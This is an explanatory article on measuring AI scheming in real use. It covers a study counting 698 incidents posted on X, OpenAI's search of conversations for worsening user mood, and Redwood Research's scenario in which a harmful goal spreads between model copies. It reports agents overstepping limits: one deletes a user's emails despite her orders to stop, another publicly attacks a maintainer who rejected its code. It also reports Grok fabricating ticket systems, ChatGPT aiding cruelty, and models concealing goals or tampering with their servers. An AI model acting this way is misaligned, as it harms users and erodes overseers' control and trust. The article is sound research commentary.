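Shaffer Shane and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London tried to avoid relying on news coverage by looking directly at users' posts. They counted 698 incidents posted on X between October 12, 2025 and March 12, 2026, with 4.9 times as many in the last month as in the first.

The study defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but it also counts "scheming-related" behavior, such as disobedience without concealment. The researchers searched for posts that mentioned AI, included a word suggesting scheming or an expression of shock or fear, and contained an image or a link to a shared conversation. The search returned 3.4 million posts, and a cheap language model discarded about 95% of them. Claude Opus 4.6 read the remaining 183,420, including the text in screenshots, and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. The researchers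 kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5 and merged those that described the same event.

On 52 test posts, Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other (0.77 against 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). The comparison slightly favors Claude, because a consensus is less noisy than one reviewer's opinion and the researchers picked Claude from nine models using the same 52 posts.

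Most of the incidents only just qualified, with Claude giving 516 of them a 5 and only one an 8. In that one, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used Python library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of "gatekeeping" and prejudice. The agent's owner later shared its system prompt, which contained no explicit instruction to do anything like this.

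To check whether people were simply posting more, the researchers compared the growth in incidents with the growth in two broader groups of posts.

| | First month | Last month | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |

If incidents had grown only as fast as the screened posts, the last month would have had about 111 instead of 319, so a general rise in posting about AI misbehavior explains only part of the increase.

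More use of agents could explain the rest. Several agent products came out during those five months, including OpenClaw, an open-source framework that features in some of the study's most dramatic cases. An agent has more chances to overstep than a chatbot, and it leaves a record of its commands that users can screenshot as convincing evidence. Any post without a transcript scored 0, so a move from chatbots to agents would raise the number of incidents even if people posted equally often about both. If the people who post on X used agents about three times as much by March, that would explain the remaining growth even with a constant failure rate. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate greater use and changes in reporting from a change in the models, and they have no count of the interactions in which nothing went wrong.

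Publicity may also have contributed. One case, in which OpenClaw deleted a user's emails while she told it to stop, accounted for 112 of the 895 posts. Merging duplicates reduces these to one incident, but it can't correct for people whom the story prompted to post about their own experiences.

The merging was also imperfect. Five of the 698 incidents mostly concern Replit. According to the study's appendix, one of these is a round-up of mishaps with several agents, and two are later reports of events already on the list. The earliest appears to be the loss of Lemkin's database in July 2025, before the study period. Errors like these probably change the total only slightly, but the monthly figures reflect when people posted rather than when the failures happened.

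Later figures don't continue the trend. The same group now runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which announced in August 2026 that incidents had nearly doubled in a month. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the counts as 158 in June and 306 in July, so July was slightly below the 319 of February and March. Even so, July's count alone was about twice the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added from May to July for AI harms of every kind.

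Critics have also objected to the word "scheming". Bordoloi, a columnist, argued that the report's case rested on its language rather than its data. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique published before the study, compares research on AI scheming with the failed attempts to teach apes language, which relied on striking anecdotes and lacked proper controls. The 698 incidents counter the common complaint that the behavior appears only in contrived tests. But they are still anecdotes without a control group, and many could be cases of an agent misunderstanding or forgetting an instruction.

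Only the developers have the usage totals needed to calculate a rate of misaligned behavior. *We should start looking for scheming in the wild*, an earlier essay, urged them to search their own usage data and included a guess that something scheming-related might turn up once in 10,000 ordinary runs. OpenAI later measured lies about tools in about 1 in 480 of GPT-5.4's replies, so the rate depends heavily on which behavior is counted.

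Believable falsehoods are missing from the 698 cases because users who believe them don't post them, and because the scoring instructions excluded invented facts unless the model seemed to have a strategic reason for inventing them. One that was included went on for several months. Grok told a user about review queues, ticket numbers and waiting times for proposed edits to Grokipedia, xAI's encyclopedia, although it had no access to any such system. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports that software developers posted most of the observatory's cases this year. Developers are better able than most people to check what an AI system did.

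### Failures found through users' reactions

A user's worsening mood can reveal a failure even when the user doesn't report it. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used this signal to search ChatGPT conversations for problems it had no test for. Reasoning models looked for conversations in which the user became more upset, assessed whether ChatGPT had done anything to cause it, and grouped the results by theme. Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of OpenAI's Model Spec.

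A user who had felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where its epicenter was. ChatGPT relied on outdated sources, confidently described a weaker earthquake somewhere else, and repeated its answer each time the user questioned it. In another conversation, ChatGPT helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry, and kept suggesting stronger tactics on request. The user never objected. The conversation stood out only because the user grew anxious about whether she would reply, and the reviewing model then identified the advice as harmful to her.

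The first case came to light only because the user knew the answer was wrong. Someone who had just heard about an earthquake might have believed the answer. Finding the second case took some luck, because the user was distressed but was not complaining about ChatGPT.

Violations were found twice as often in conversations with a worsening mood, but most would still be in other conversations. OpenAI did not publish the share of conversations with a worsening mood, but if it were 10%, they would account for only about 18% of the conversations with violations. The true difference may be smaller than twofold, because a user's complaint makes the mistake easier for the reviewing model to find.

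Searching for unhappy users is especially likely to miss sycophancy. A user whose bad plan ChatGPT calls brilliant will probably feel better, at least until the conversation ends. Such a search could have missed much of what was wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025, just as the A/B tests did.

The method finds real differences between models. Without being told what to expect, the reviewing models identified that GPT-5 had a colder tone than GPT-4o and made fewer untrue statements. OpenAI already knew about both differences. In a separate test, more capable reviewers did better, with GPT-5 ahead of o3 and o3 ahead of o1. Sheahan did not report how many of the problems were new to OpenAI. The published examples are mostly familiar problems, such as overconfidence and promises to work in the background.

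### Misalignment that starts on rare inputs

Testing before release can miss a failure when no test contains the input that triggers it. In May 2026, Alex Mallen argued in Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* that this is the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer's aims in the near future.

In Mallen's scenario, a model has mostly benign motives and passes its tests honestly. After release, someone gives one copy an unusually ambitious task, with more computing power and wider access than any test offered, and it adopts a harmful long-term goal. The goal then spreads from that copy to many others, for example through shared code, text on the internet or tampering with the servers that run them. Mallen thinks this could happen at a lower level of ability than the more familiar scenario in which a model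 hides its goals from testers, because here the model has nothing to hide during testing. He considers it quite unlikely with current models, which are poor at stealth and long-term planning.

His main precedent is Grok's use of the name MechaHitler. Grok 4 picked up the name from web pages about the earlier posts, so unwanted behavior can spread this way. But added instructions had probably triggered the original posts, and repeating a nickname is very different from pursuing a goal. OpenAI's long-running model is better evidence for the first half of the argument, because staff saw it get around restrictions in ways that earlier tests had missed. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this behavior spread to other copies.

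Developers have searched large samples of real traffic and found few new kinds of failure. OpenAI's search of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations found none. Calculator hacking was new when it appeared in GPT-5.1, but it was a form of reward hacking, which researchers already knew well. OpenAI assumed it would need at least ten cases to spot a new kind of failure, so the search can reliably find only kinds that occur at least once in about 35,000 replies. However, a harmful goal that spread widely would not be rare, so regular audits should have a good chance of catching it unless the model also learned to conceal it.

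In Redwood Research's post, Mallen considers a similar argument, that earlier models did not spread misalignment and so a slightly better one probably won't either. He finds this somewhat reasonable if the new model does similar work to the old ones, but less so as models get better at the skills the scenario requires. He also argues that a model that isn't planning ahead may not make clumsy early attempts that developers would notice. It may not try at all without a good opportunity, so its first attempts could come when they are most likely to succeed.

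The reply is convincing for ordinary chat, where audits are large and a model can do little to influence its other copies. It is much weaker for agents working inside AI companies, which are Mallen's main concern. OpenAI's traffic study left out business accounts and the company's coding agent, and a model in ordinary chat rarely has access to the servers that run it.
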